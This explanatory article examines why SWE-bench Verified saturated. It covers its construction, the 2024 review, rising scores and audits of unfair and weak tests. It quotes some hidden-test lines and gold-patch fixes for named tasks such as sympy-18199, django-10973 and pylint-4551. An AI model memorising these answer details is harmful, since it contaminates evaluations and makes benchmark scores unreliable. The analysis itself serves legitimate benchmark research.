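# Why SWE-bench Verified no longer separates the best coding models

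## How SWE-bench Verified is built and scored

SWE-bench Verified tests AI systems on a fixed set of 500 programming problems and marks their solutions automatically. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (13 August 2024) presented it as a cleaned-up selection from SWE-bench, a larger collection that Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues had released the year before. A system's score is the percentage of problems it solves, and developers soon routinely reported it when announcing new models. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33 percent when the benchmark launched. By September 2026, models from three different companies scored above 96 percent, and developers had begun to leave the benchmark out of their announcements. Much of the reason it stopped separating the best systems is where the problems came from and how solutions are scored.

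### From a GitHub issue to a score

SWE-bench is built from material on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Users report a fault in a program by writing a description of it, called an issue. Someone then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they are satisfied. SWE-bench uses merged pull requests, and the issues they resolved, from 12 popular open-source projects written in the programming language Python. It includes only pull requests that also changed the project's tests, which are small programs that run the code and check its results.

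Each pull request became one task. According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, the model receives the text of the issue and the repository (the project's full code) as it stood before the fix. The graders hold back the gold patch, which is the code change a human wrote to fix the issue, and the test patch, which contains the accompanying changes to the test files.

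Django, a framework for building websites, supplies nearly half the tasks, and the five largest of the 12 projects supply over 80 percent. Half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain also cite an Amazon analysis that classed 87 percent of the tasks as bug fixes and the rest as feature requests or code cleanup.

Software scores each task by applying the model's change to the repository and running two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied, so they check whether the model's change fixes the fault. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the gold patch, so they check whether the model's change breaks something else. They come only from the test files that the test patch changes. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both sets passes, with no partial credit. The final score is the percentage of the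 500 tasks resolved, so each task is worth 0.2 percentage points.

One of the simplest tasks comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. Its function `kernS` turns a typed formula into an algebraic expression. A user reported that `kernS` crashed on the formula `(2*x)/(x-1)` because it used the variable `kern` before assigning it a value. A model can find the function, reproduce the crash with the example in the issue, edit the code and submit. The fail-to-pass test then runs `kernS` on the same formula and checks that the result equals `2*x/(x-1)`. This test crashes on the old code but passes once the bug is fixed, whichever of several possible repairs the model chose. If the repair broke another formula covered by the regression tests, the model would get no credit for the task.

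A language model cannot open files or run commands on its own, so every evaluation uses a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and prompts and runs it in a loop. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a simple scaffold that provides a command line and file-editing tools inside an isolated container. The model takes one action, reads the output, and repeats until it submits or uses up its token budget (the amount of text it may read and write). Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the project's history from after the issue, because that history contains the human fix. It also tells the model not to modify the tests, because even a sensible change to the code's structure, such as renaming a function, would make the original tests fail.

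The number of tasks varies between evaluators. Epoch AI leaves out 16 that do not run reliably on its machines and scores 484. OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later releases. The public SWE-bench leaderboard includes both simple agent loops and elaborate systems that make several attempts at each task. To compare models alone, its maintainers run them all in one minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, which gives them only a command line.

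### The annotation campaign of 2024

"Verified" refers to a human review that OpenAI organised because many tasks in the original collection were unfair. In one task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue described a function that ignored its `copy` argument. The hidden test passed only if the new code raised a deprecation warning with the exact wording the maintainers had chosen while discussing the pull request. Someone who had read only the issue would have been very unlikely to produce that wording.

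OpenAI had 93 developers experienced in Python review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench. To qualify, candidates had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's own engineers had carefully labelled. Reviewers did not need to know a project beforehand, but they had time to familiarise themselves with its code.

Three reviewers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how badly the issue text under-specified the problem and on how far the fail-to-pass tests rejected valid solutions. Labels of 0 and 1 meant minor problems at most, while 2 and 3 meant the task was unfit for use. Reviewers could also report any other major fault in a free-text field. OpenAI kept the most severe label for each question and removed the task if either label was 2 or higher, or if any reviewer had reported another major fault. One reviewer's label of 2 was therefore enough to remove a task that the other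 two had labelled 0.

The rule removed 68.3 percent of the tasks the reviewers read. They flagged 38.3 percent for vague issue texts and 61.1 percent for unfair tests, so at least 31 percent must have had both faults. Roughly 540 tasks remained. OpenAI selected 500 of these, including as many as possible of the tasks it rated at more than an hour's work and choosing the rest at random.

OpenAI concedes that the filter was probably too strict, but it accepted losing some good tasks to be more confident in the ones it kept. As Brand and Denain point out, the remaining tasks are a somewhat biased sample of programming work, because they have clear issues and well-defined solutions, and engineers often have to work without either.

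In the same campaign, reviewers estimated each task's difficulty by judging how long an experienced engineer would need to decide on a solution and write it, assuming the task itself was sound. The counts below are derived from OpenAI's figures and from Brand and Denain, who also measured how many lines the gold patch changes on average.

| Estimated time | Tasks | Share of the 500 | Average lines changed |
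| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | under 1% | – |

Nine in ten tasks are thus small jobs by the reviewers' estimates, compared with 77.8 percent in the original collection. These estimates may be too low. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, had engineers fix six of the tasks. Four were labelled "under 15 minutes", and took the engineers 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to correct the scale, and Brand and Denain note that nobody recorded how well the engineers knew the projects. But patch sizes rise with the time estimates, so the order of the categories seems more reliable than the times themselves.

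After the cleaning, GPT-4o's score more than doubled, from 16 percent on the original SWE-bench in its best open-source scaffold to 33.2 percent on the new set. An easier mix of tasks explains only part of the increase, because OpenAI also found higher scores within individual difficulty categories, most clearly in the two easiest, which contain most of the tasks. We would expect this pattern if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not merely hard ones.

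Reviewers can miss faults when they rely on reading. A careful reader can see that an issue is vague, or that a test requires a warning whose exact wording nobody could guess. Noticing that a reasonable-looking test will reject a valid solution is much harder, because the reviewer first has to think of that solution. Strong models' failed attempts supply such solutions, but there were few strong models in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company later re-examined 138 tasks that one of its better models had not solved consistently. All of them had passed the first review, but OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4 percent.

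The severity scale also covered only one kind of error, since both questions were about flaws that would make a good solver fail. Reviewers had no scale for tests too lax to catch a wrong fix, and could only mention them in the free-text field. It is also impossible to tell from an issue and its tests whether a model saw the solution during training. This is a risk because the tasks come from public web pages, as OpenAI acknowledged at the launch.

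### Leading scores from 2024 to 2026

Scores rose quickly in the first year, then more slowly. OpenAI reports that the leading score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, a gain of 30 tasks, in the six months before 23 February 2026. CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmarks, credits the 80.9 to Claude Opus 4.5. The slowdown led OpenAI to ask whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It concluded that the benchmark no longer suited the most advanced models, announced that it had stopped reporting the scores, and recommended that other developers stop too.

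Anthropic kept reporting SWE-bench Verified scores for a few months in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, lists 93.9 percent for that model, 80.8 for its predecessor Claude Opus 4.6, and 80.6 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mythos Preview ended the plateau near 80 by resolving about 65 more tasks than Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale.

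Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.8, with a *System Card* (2026) dated 28 May, and Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with a *System Card* (2026) dated 9 June. R&D World (2026) compiled their scores from Anthropic's documents. The highest score reported by a developer is 96.0 percent, averaged over five runs, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July.

| Date | Model | Score (%) | Source |
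| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2 | OpenAI |
| About August 2025 | Leading model | 74.9 | OpenAI |
| By February 2026 | Leading model | 80.9 | OpenAI |
| By April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6 | Anthropic |
| By April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | Anthropic |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9 | Anthropic |
| 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6 | R&D World |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0 | R&D World |
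| 9 June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5 | R&D World |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 96.0 | Anthropic |

The later rows are all Claude models, mainly because other developers had stopped publicizing their scores, even though their models did about as well. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives results for models from several companies in the same minimal scaffold. On 1 September 2026, it listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0 percent, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 at 96.4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2.

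By autumn the benchmark was disappearing from Anthropic's documents too. The card for Claude Opus 5 had already moved the Verified score out of the summary table and into the text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports SWE-bench Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal but no longer Verified. On 24 November the coding company Cognition compared its new model with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon, and the table in its *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) used five other tests. Vals AI has archived Verified as saturated and does not run it on new models.

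### Discriminating power

The benchmark has lost discriminating power, the degree to which a test's scores distinguish solvers of different ability within a given group. Suppose three systems, A, B and C, take a test of ten tasks. All three resolve the first seven tasks. None resolves the eighth, because its hidden test is broken. A and B resolve the ninth, and only A resolves the tenth. The scores are 9, 8 and 7, and only the last two tasks determine the ranking.

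Now suppose that B and C improve until they can resolve the ninth and tenth tasks as well. All three systems then score 9, because they resolve the same nine tasks and fail the broken one. The test can no longer rank them, though A may still be much better at engineering work that the ten tasks do not cover. The tasks have not changed, and they would still rank a group of weaker systems.

If *k* out of *n* systems resolve a task, the task separates *k*(*n* − *k*) pairs of systems. That number is zero when all systems succeed or all fail, and largest when about half succeed. A task is discordant for a pair of systems if one resolves it and the other does not, and only discordant tasks can produce a difference between the pair's scores.

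The top three scores at Vals AI correspond to 485, 482 and 481 resolved tasks out of 500. The four-task gap between first and third is smaller than the five-task gap between Vals AI's score for Claude Opus 5 and the average Anthropic measured for the same model. On FrontierCode 2.0, one of the newer tests in Cognition's table, eight models range from 19.9 to 47.3 percent, and 3.5 points separate the top three.

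## Tests that reject correct fixes

Programmers usually write a test to confirm that their own fix works. They have little reason to make it accept other fixes, because only one fix goes into the project. SWE-bench uses these tests to judge code by solvers who have never seen the original fix. As Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, a test can depend on a choice the issue leaves open, such as the wording of an error message. A solver who chooses differently can repair the reported fault and still get no credit.

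### OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks

The audit that led OpenAI to abandon the benchmark in February 2026 covered the 138 tasks (27.6 percent of the set) that o3, one of its reasoning models, did not solve consistently over 64 runs. OpenAI did not publish its cut-off for "consistently", so the group may include tasks that o3 solved in many runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, twice as many as in 2024, and a separate team rechecked any problem that an engineer flagged.

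The engineers found material faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks. OpenAI defines these as faults in the tests or the issue text that make a task extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. The task counts below are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 | Share of all 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow tests | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
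| Wide tests | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| No material fault found | 56 | 40.6% | 11.2% |

A fix can do everything the issue describes and still fail if the tests check for something the issue leaves out. Narrow tests require a specific implementation detail, and wide tests check additional behaviour.

In its summary, OpenAI attributes the whole 59.4 percent to tests that reject correct solutions. Its breakdown supports only 54.3 percent, or 75 tasks, because OpenAI does not describe the seven "other" faults.

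### A function name the issue never mentions

OpenAI illustrates narrow tests with the task pylint-4551. Pylint checks Python code for mistakes and comes with a tool called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of the classes in a program. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, which Python programmers can write next to a variable to show what kind of value it should hold. In the user's example, a class takes a parameter written `a: str = None` and stores it as `self.a`. The hint marks `a` as a string, and the user wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

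One reasonable fix extends the code that works out each attribute's type. When an attribute gets its value from a parameter, the new code looks up that parameter's type hint and shows it in the diagram. An engineer might put this step in a small helper function called `type_from_hint` in `inspector.py`. Pyreverse would then label the attribute in the user's example `a : str`, as requested.

One of the hidden test files contains this line:

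```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The test file imports a function called `get_annotation` from `utils.py`. Because `utils.py` has no such function, Python stops with an import error before running any tests in the test file, so all of them count as failed even if the diagrams are correct.

The name comes from the original fix. The contributor summarized the change on the issue's GitHub page, *Use Python type hints for UML generation*. The contributor moved the code that reads type hints into reusable functions in `utils.py` and wrote tests for those functions. This was sensible, but the user had not asked for it. The contributor also made the diagrams mark attributes as optional based on their default values, which was also not requested in the issue.

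Debian's *test_utils.py*, a later copy of pylint's tests, calls `get_annotation` on a piece of parsed code and compares the `name` of the returned object with an exact label. If the original tests worked the same way, a solver would have to guess what `get_annotation` takes and returns, as well as its name and location.

Other narrow tests require a particular value. In the task django-16667, a date-entry form crashed when someone submitted an enormous year, month or day. According to Aggarwal and Hu, the test requires the repaired code to return exactly the text `0-0-0`, although the issue does not specify what to return. The form already returned other invalid dates as the user had typed them. A fix that did the same for enormous numbers would stop the crash but fail the test.

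### Three issues behind one description

OpenAI's example of a wide test is sympy-18199. SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function solves equations of the form *x*ⁿ ≡ *a* (mod *p*), which means it looks for a number *x* such that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. Citing `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, a user reported that the function missed the solution *x* = 0, which always works when *a* is a multiple of *p*.

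When *p* is prime, two lines are enough to fix this:

```python
if a % p == 0:
    return [0] if all_roots else 0
```

The first line checks whether *a* is a multiple of *p*. The second returns zero, or a list containing only zero if the caller asked for all solutions. That list is complete because a prime that divides *x*ⁿ must also divide *x*, so zero is the only solution up to multiples of *p*.

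However, the pull request behind this task resolved three issues, and the task description contains the text of only one. The pull request also made `nthroot_mod` work when *p* is composite (a product of smaller primes), which takes much more work and which the two-line fix doesn't handle. To solve *x*³ ≡ 8 (mod 35), for example, the function has to solve the equation separately modulo 5 and 7, the prime factors of 35, and then combine the results. The solution is 2 modulo 5, and the solutions are 1, 2 and 4 modulo 7, which combine to give 2, 22 and 32 modulo 35.

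The hidden tests cover all three issues. OpenAI reports that models often implemented the described fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two. A model could pass by extending the function to composite numbers without being asked, so the task partly measures whether a model does more than the user requested, which is not clearly desirable in a bug fix.

Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, compared all 500 issues with their pull requests and found 12 tasks in which the pull request resolves several issues but the description covers only one. They also found a task from the astronomy library Astropy in which the issue asks for an error message naming the missing columns, but the test accepts only the maintainers' exact sentence.

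### What the 59.4 percent describes

The 59.4 percent applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI chose because o3 often failed them, not to the whole benchmark. A broken test is one reason a model fails, so flawed tasks were bound to be more common in this group than in the full set. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of how researchers judge automatic bug fixes, also notes that OpenAI selected the tasks because models performed inconsistently on them.

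The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4 percent of the 500 tasks. If OpenAI's engineers judged them correctly, the true share is at least that high, because the engineers did not review the other 362. Those tasks can at least be passed, since o3 solved them consistently without seeing the tests.

A test can be unfair even if most solvers pass it. It may require a detail that the issue leaves open but most solvers choose anyway, perhaps because it follows the project's habits or because they saw the original fix in training. Aggarwal and Hu used two AI models as judges to look for unfair tests in the whole benchmark, then compared the judgments with the results of the 30 best systems on the public leaderboard. The judges flagged 85 percent of the tasks that none of these systems resolved, but only 5 percent of those that at least 90 percent resolved. They also found arbitrary requirements, including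 an exact error message and a fixed order for a list, in four tasks that human reviewers had considered fair and nearly all the leading systems passed. Such flaws hardly affect a comparison between strong models, because nearly all of these models pass anyway.

The audit also shows that o3 had real weaknesses. In 56 of the 138 tasks, six or more engineers found nothing materially wrong, so broken tests do not explain those failures. In early 2026 the difficult part of the benchmark therefore mixed fair and unfair problems, and a score could not show which kind a model had failed.

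### Why the reviewers of 2024 missed these flaws

In 2024, each task had three reviewers, any one of whom could have had it removed. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* warned them about tests that rely on a new function, variable name or error message that the issue does not mention, which is almost exactly the fault in pylint-4551. The instructions also told reviewers to open the original pull request. The pull request for sympy-18199 begins by listing the three issues it fixes.

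The rating scale is part of the explanation. Reviewers gave a test a 1 if it might miss "some unusual solutions", which kept the task in, and a 2 if it might miss "perfectly reasonable" solutions, which removed the task. Whether a task stayed in therefore depended on whether a reviewer thought an alternative fix was unusual or reasonable.

Reviewers also studied the gold patch before rating the tests. Someone who has just read a solution built around `get_annotation` may find it natural for the tests to use that function. However, the only direct evidence concerns AI models. When Aggarwal and Hu showed their AI judges the original fix, the judges detected unfair tests about as well as they had without it, though people may react differently.

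There is better evidence that reviewers simply disagreed. In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) measured agreement in OpenAI's published ratings with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.41 for test fairness and between 0.21 and 0.24 for issue clarity. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before they rely on such ratings.

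Oliva and colleagues then tried the same procedure. Seven software engineering researchers rated 840 tasks from a similar collection over seven weeks and met regularly to discuss disagreements, but their agreement never reached 0.67. They agreed least about the tests when they moved to a project they did not know well. Oliva and colleagues concluded that reliable reviewing on this scale requires people who actively work on each project. OpenAI had not asked for such reviewers. Based on their estimate of the total time OpenAI's campaign took, each review lasted about 27 minutes on average.

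When flaws are common, inconsistent reviewers can miss many of them, even if one objection is enough to reject a task. Suppose that 1,000 of the 1,699 tasks had unfair tests and that each of the three reviewers noticed the problem half the time, independently of the others. All three would miss it in one case out of eight, so 125 unfair tasks would survive this check. That could be enough to matter, since only about 540 tasks passed the whole review. The detection rate is invented, but reviewers for OpenAI did flag close to 1,000 tasks for unfair tests.

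### Other estimates of the error rate

Before OpenAI's audit, Brand and Denain had estimated for Epoch AI that only 5 to 10 percent of the tasks were flawed. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the leaderboard in June 2025 had solved. They inspected 40 of these and judged 14, or 35 percent, to be invalid because of unclear issues or overly restrictive tests. If the same share of all 85 were invalid, about 6 percent of the benchmark's tasks would be flawed. Applying the rate as well to tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved raised the estimate to about 10 percent.

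Epoch AI's upper estimate of 10 percent means about 50 invalid tasks. At a rate of 35 percent, these would come from roughly 140 difficult tasks, almost as many as in OpenAI's group. The two estimates therefore differ mainly in the share of difficult tasks that reviewers judged to be flawed, which was 35 percent for Epoch AI and 59.4 percent for OpenAI. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the 40 tasks were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for Epoch AI's rate would run from about 22 to 50 percent, below OpenAI's rate.

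Brand and Denain wrote that Epoch AI's review was deliberately strict, to find an upper limit. The reviewers rejected one task because its issue mentioned negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes, which many engineers would consider a fair extension. OpenAI had more reviewers per task, who may have found faults that Epoch AI's reviewers missed. The 5 to 10 percent range also assumes that tasks solved by three or more of the five submissions have no faults.

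#### The Auto Benchmark Audit

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (May 2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues used an AI agent to search for faults in 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Their Auto Benchmark Audit found major faults in 25.7 percent of the tasks. This average is a poor guide to SWE-bench Verified because it includes fields such as medicine, where the rate was 41.5 percent. The rate among coding benchmarks was 14.1 percent. On Verified, the agent found major faults in 21 of the 500 tasks, or 4.2 percent, and only minor faults in another 36.

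These counts come from the audit's static mode, in which the agent reads the task and its tests but no attempts to solve it. In trajectory mode, the agent also reads records of attempts by AI systems and usually finds more major faults.

According to the paper's abstract, removing the flagged tasks raised the average score on Verified by 9.9 percent, which the appendix shows to be percentage points. That gain depends on removing tasks with minor faults as well as major ones. The leading system rose from 79.2 to 90.8 percent when both kinds were removed, but only to 84.1 percent when just the major ones were. Removing only the major ones raised the scores of the 15 leading systems by between 4.1 and 5.3 points each. By the audit's definition, a competent developer can overcome a minor fault with some deliberate work, so the smaller gain is the better measure of how much unfair tests lower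 scores.

The score gains imply that the trajectory mode flagged at least 75 tasks, compared with 57 for the static mode. One system had resolved 374 of the 500 tasks, and its score rose to 88.0 percent after the removals. Even if it had failed every task removed, at most 425 tasks could have remained.

Higher scores do not prove that the removed tasks were unfair, because removing tasks that most systems fail raises the average whether those tasks are broken or just hard. An agent that reads failed attempts might also attribute every failure to the benchmark. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues checked for this and found that the agent also flagged tasks that AI systems had passed.

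Human reviewers checked 25 of the major faults that the agent had reported on Verified in trajectory mode. They fully agreed with 23 (92 percent) and at least partly agreed with 24 (96 percent). In a separate check of 56 major faults from static mode, spread over 12 benchmarks, they fully agreed with 73 percent and at least partly agreed with 91 percent. The 21 major faults counted on Verified came from static mode, so the 92 percent does not apply to them. Nor does it measure how many real faults the agent missed. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, the agent found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers had independently decided to fix. On Verified, it reported major faults in both pylint-4551 and sympy-18199.

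#### Unfair tests across all 500 tasks

Wang, Xu and He found 68 tasks, or 13.6 percent, in which the pull request and the issue did not match. Their definition covers more than unfair tests, since it includes 30 tasks in which the human fix was incomplete or introduced a new bug, and the tests for such tasks can still accept correct solutions. Removing all 68 raised scores by 2.77 points on average.

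The highest estimate comes from Aggarwal and Hu, who studied only unfair tests. They used two AI models to judge whether each task's tests would pass every correct fix that competent developers might reasonably write. These hypothetical developers know the project and have read the issue, but have not seen the tests or the original fix. For 117 tasks, or 23 percent, both models judged that the tests would reject at least one such fix. In 78 of these, the tests accepted only one of several valid results, such as an exact message. In the other 39, passing depended on how the programmer had written the fix.

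Aggarwal and Hu first tried the method on tasks whose tests were already known to be fair or unfair. The models flagged 100 of the 112 tasks with unfair tests and 4 of the 94 with fair ones. If they made errors at the same rates on the full benchmark, the missed tasks and false alarms would nearly cancel out, and the true share of tasks with unfair tests would be about 22 or 23 percent. But the known tasks were mostly clear cases. For example, all three reviewers in 2024 had rejected 67 of the 112 tasks with unfair tests. The two models also agreed less often on the full set, so they probably made more mistakes there.

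A second experiment tested whether the rejected fixes were correct. Aggarwal and Hu had a model relax the unfair requirements in the flagged tests, then regraded 2,186 failed solutions from the 30 leading systems. Of these, 61 percent passed, which would add 33 to 60 resolved tasks to each system's score. Some may still have been wrong, since a looser test can also let bad solutions through. When the researchers forced the model to relax tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 percent of the failed solutions passed. The much higher rate on flagged tasks suggests that the original tests had rejected many correct fixes, but the true share was probably below 61 percent.

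| Source | Tasks examined | What counted as a flaw | Flawed tasks | Share of all 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brand and Denain | 40 that five leading systems all failed | Unclear issue or overly restrictive test | 14 | 5–10%, extrapolated |
| OpenAI | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | Fault that makes the task extremely hard or impossible | 82 | At least 16.4% |
| Auto Benchmark Audit, static mode | All 500 | Major fault that most developers could not overcome | 21 | 4.2% |
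| Wang, Xu and He | All 500 | Mismatch between issue and pull request | 68 | 13.6% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 | Some reasonable correct fix would fail | 117 | 23.4% |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from differing definitions. Aggarwal and Hu would count a test that rejects one reasonable fix in five as unfair, because some correct fixes fail. The Auto Benchmark Audit would not call this a major fault, because most developers would pass. The lower figure is closer to the number of tasks that are nearly impossible without inside knowledge, and the higher one to the number that a good engineer could fail through bad luck. Both kinds of task can distort a comparison between two models, since a nearly impossible task favours a model that has memorized the original fix, and a test that rejects one fix in five sometimes gives equally good models different results by chance.

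### Tasks that fail because of the environment

Some tasks reject correct fixes for reasons unrelated to what the tests check. To run a test, the grader has to recreate an old version of the project and the software it depends on. If this goes wrong, even the gold patch can fail. OpenAI listed this problem in 2024 as one of the reasons for creating Verified.

The 16 tasks that Epoch AI leaves out are of this kind. Typically, their tests need internet access or the project's code is incompatible with the software versions the task specifies. Leaving them out usually makes little difference to a model's score. GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9 percent on the public leaderboard with all 500 tasks, and would have scored 59.8 percent without these 16. In the worst case, a model that solved every other task and none of the 16 would lose 3.2 points on the full benchmark. That is unlikely, because systems on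 the public leaderboard have solved 11 of the 16 at least once.

Small differences matter more near the top of the scale. A model that resolved 480 of the 500 tasks, including 11 of the 16 that Epoch AI excludes, would score 96.0 percent on the full set and 96.9 percent on Epoch AI's 484 tasks. This 0.9-point difference is slightly larger than the 0.8 points between the first and third models on Vals AI's list.

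## Tests that accept wrong fixes

A weak test checks only part of the behaviour a fix should have, so a wrong fix can pass and the issue counts as resolved. This makes scores too high, whereas unfair tests and faulty environments make them too low. In 2024, OpenAI's reviewers rated tests only for unfairness to good solutions, and many weak tests stayed in the benchmark.

### Why wrong fixes pass

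A fail-to-pass test only has to fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch. Programmers often build such a test around the example in the bug report, perhaps with a variation or two. They know how their own code handles other inputs, so they have little reason to test those. Another solver's code may mishandle those inputs and still pass.

The task django-10973 asks for a change in how Django starts the command-line program of the PostgreSQL database. Django should hand over the user's password in an environment variable, a named value that one program passes to another. The core of the gold patch is short:

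```python
if passwd:
    subprocess_env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
```

The call to `str()` turns the password into text. Without it, Python raises an error if the password is not text, such as the number 123456 typed without quotation marks. The original test tries only the password `'secret'`, which is already text. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found 25 AI-written patches that left out the conversion and passed. One came from TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, which led the public leaderboard at the time. Some programmers might not call this a bug, since a user can avoid the crash by adding quotation marks.

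The original test runs the line that matters, so a tool that records which lines a test runs would not have revealed the problem. Yu, Cao and colleagues call this a semantic blind spot, meaning that the test runs the right code but never with an input that exposes the mistake. They use "coverage gap" for the simpler case in which the test never runs the affected code.

### Comparing patches with the human fix

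*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes an early manual check of 251 patches that one GPT-4 system wrote for the original SWE-bench. The check found that 12.75 percent of the patches were wrong but passed the tests. Checking by hand is slow, and later studies automated much of it.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 passing patches from three systems that scored between 53.0 and 62.2 percent on Verified. The grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break another part of the project and still pass. The researchers first ran all of each project's test files, once with the generated patch and once with the gold patch, and looked for tests that passed only with the gold patch. They discarded tests with unstable results and tests that only check code formatting.

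Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8 percent) failed, which lowered the three scores by 4.5 points on average. In django-13279, for example, one system changed how Django encodes session data in a way that was incompatible with Django's existing decoding function. Django already had a test that caught this, but the benchmark does not run the file that contains it. Failures like these are hard to dispute, because the projects' own developers wrote the tests and the gold patches pass them.

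The researchers then built a tool, PatchDiff, to find errors that the existing tests miss. It gives a language model the generated patch, the gold patch and the code that uses the changed functions, and the model has to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6 percent), including 215 that the developers' full set of tests had not caught.

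One wrong fix that passed the tests was a patch for sympy-22714. SymPy does not allow points with imaginary coordinates, but when a user turned off automatic evaluation, it also rejected points with ordinary coordinates. The gold patch corrects the check. The generated patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off, so SymPy accepts ordinary points again but also accepts imaginary ones. PatchDiff exposed the mistake by creating a point with an imaginary coordinate. SymPy raised the proper error with the gold patch but not with the generated one.

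A patch that behaves differently from the gold patch may still be right. Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51 because the issues did not specify the detail on which the patch and the gold patch differed. Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 broke something that had worked before, 6 fixed only part of the problem, and 5 contained unnecessary changes or coding errors. Running all the developers' tests would have caught only half of the 22.

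If the 77 are typical, about 11 percent of all the passing patches were wrong, which inflated scores by 6.4 points. This estimate counts none of the 51 undecided patches as wrong. If all of them were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31 percent.

### New tests and a faulty log parser

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to add tests to the benchmark. The model read the issue, the original tests and the project's code, chose where new tests belonged and wrote dozens of versions. When the gold patch and a generated patch gave different results on a new test, two of the researchers examined the case by hand. The study found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks, and 92 of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks were wrong.

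The task seaborn-3010, from a library for drawing charts, has a weak test. A function that fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values must handle missing data. The original test includes missing values in both *x* and *y*, but never in only one of them. A system from IBM removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. If the data contain three pairs and the last *y* is missing, the function is left with three *x* values and two *y* values, so it raises an error instead of dropping the third pair.

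Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found a fault in the parser, the program that the grading software uses to extract each test's name and result from a text log. In some Django logs, a test's name appears on one line and its description and result on the next. The parser recorded the description, such as "Regression for #9362", as the name. It misread 55 tests this way in one task. If the parser misses a test, failing that test doesn't count against a patch. After the researchers corrected the parser, the lists of required tests changed for 271 of the 500 tasks, and 79 patches that had passed now failed.

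The new tests and the corrected parser together exposed 169 wrongly passed patches, some of them caught by both. That is only about four per system, or less than one percentage point, but the scores were so close that 11 of the 45 systems on the leaderboard (24.4 percent) changed rank. Amazon's Q Developer Agent had led with 55.0 percent, ahead of devlo with 54.2. Removing seven wrong patches from Q Developer Agent's total and three from devlo's left both at 53.6 percent.

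### Tests aimed at plausible mistakes

SWE-ABS goes further by writing wrong fixes on purpose and checking whether the tests catch them. GPT-5 first writes new tests based on the issue, the gold patch and the original tests. It then reviews these tests and loosens any that depend on details of the gold patch, such as exact error messages. SWE-ABS then finds the lines of code that affect the changed lines or depend on them, and GPT-5 adds tests for any of those lines that aren't yet tested.

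In the second stage, GPT-5 writes up to two mutants per task, which are altered versions of the gold patch meant to be subtly wrong but still pass the tests. Three AI judges vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the gold patch. If a wrong mutant passes all the tests, GPT-5 writes a new test to catch it. If a mutant equivalent to the gold patch fails, GPT-5 relaxes the test that rejected it. On a sample of 100 mutants, the judges agreed with human reviewers 98 percent of the time about which were equivalent.

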